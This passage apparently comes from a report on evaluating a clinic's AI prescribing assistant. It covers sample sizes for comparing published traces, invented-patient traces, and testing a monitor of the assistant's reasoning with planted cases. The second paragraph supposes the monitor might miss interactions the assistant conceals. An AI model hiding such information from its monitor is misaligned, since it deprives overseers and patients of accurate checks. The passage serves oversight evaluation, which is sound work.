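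The published version passed only weakly. It scored 63%, 3 points above the baseline, but with 400 traces and two independent scores, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −4 to 10 points. If the clinic had decided in advance to tolerate a gain of 5 points, it would need roughly 4,500 traces to show that a 3-point gain was within the limit. The clinic could instead run the assistant on invented patients and publish those traces in full. Researchers could then study the drug reasoning without learning about anyone real, and the clinic would avoid the loss of quality from differentially private synthetic text. Invented cases would be less useful, though, for studying how the assistant behaves with real patients.

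Testing the monitor matters most when the clinic switches models. OpenAI has released datasets and code for its monitorability evaluations, which the clinic could run alongside its own planted cases. If the monitor misses concealed interactions even in the original traces, giving it more access won't help. The clinic would then have to compare every prescription with the patient's medicines, a check that doesn't depend on what the assistant wrote.
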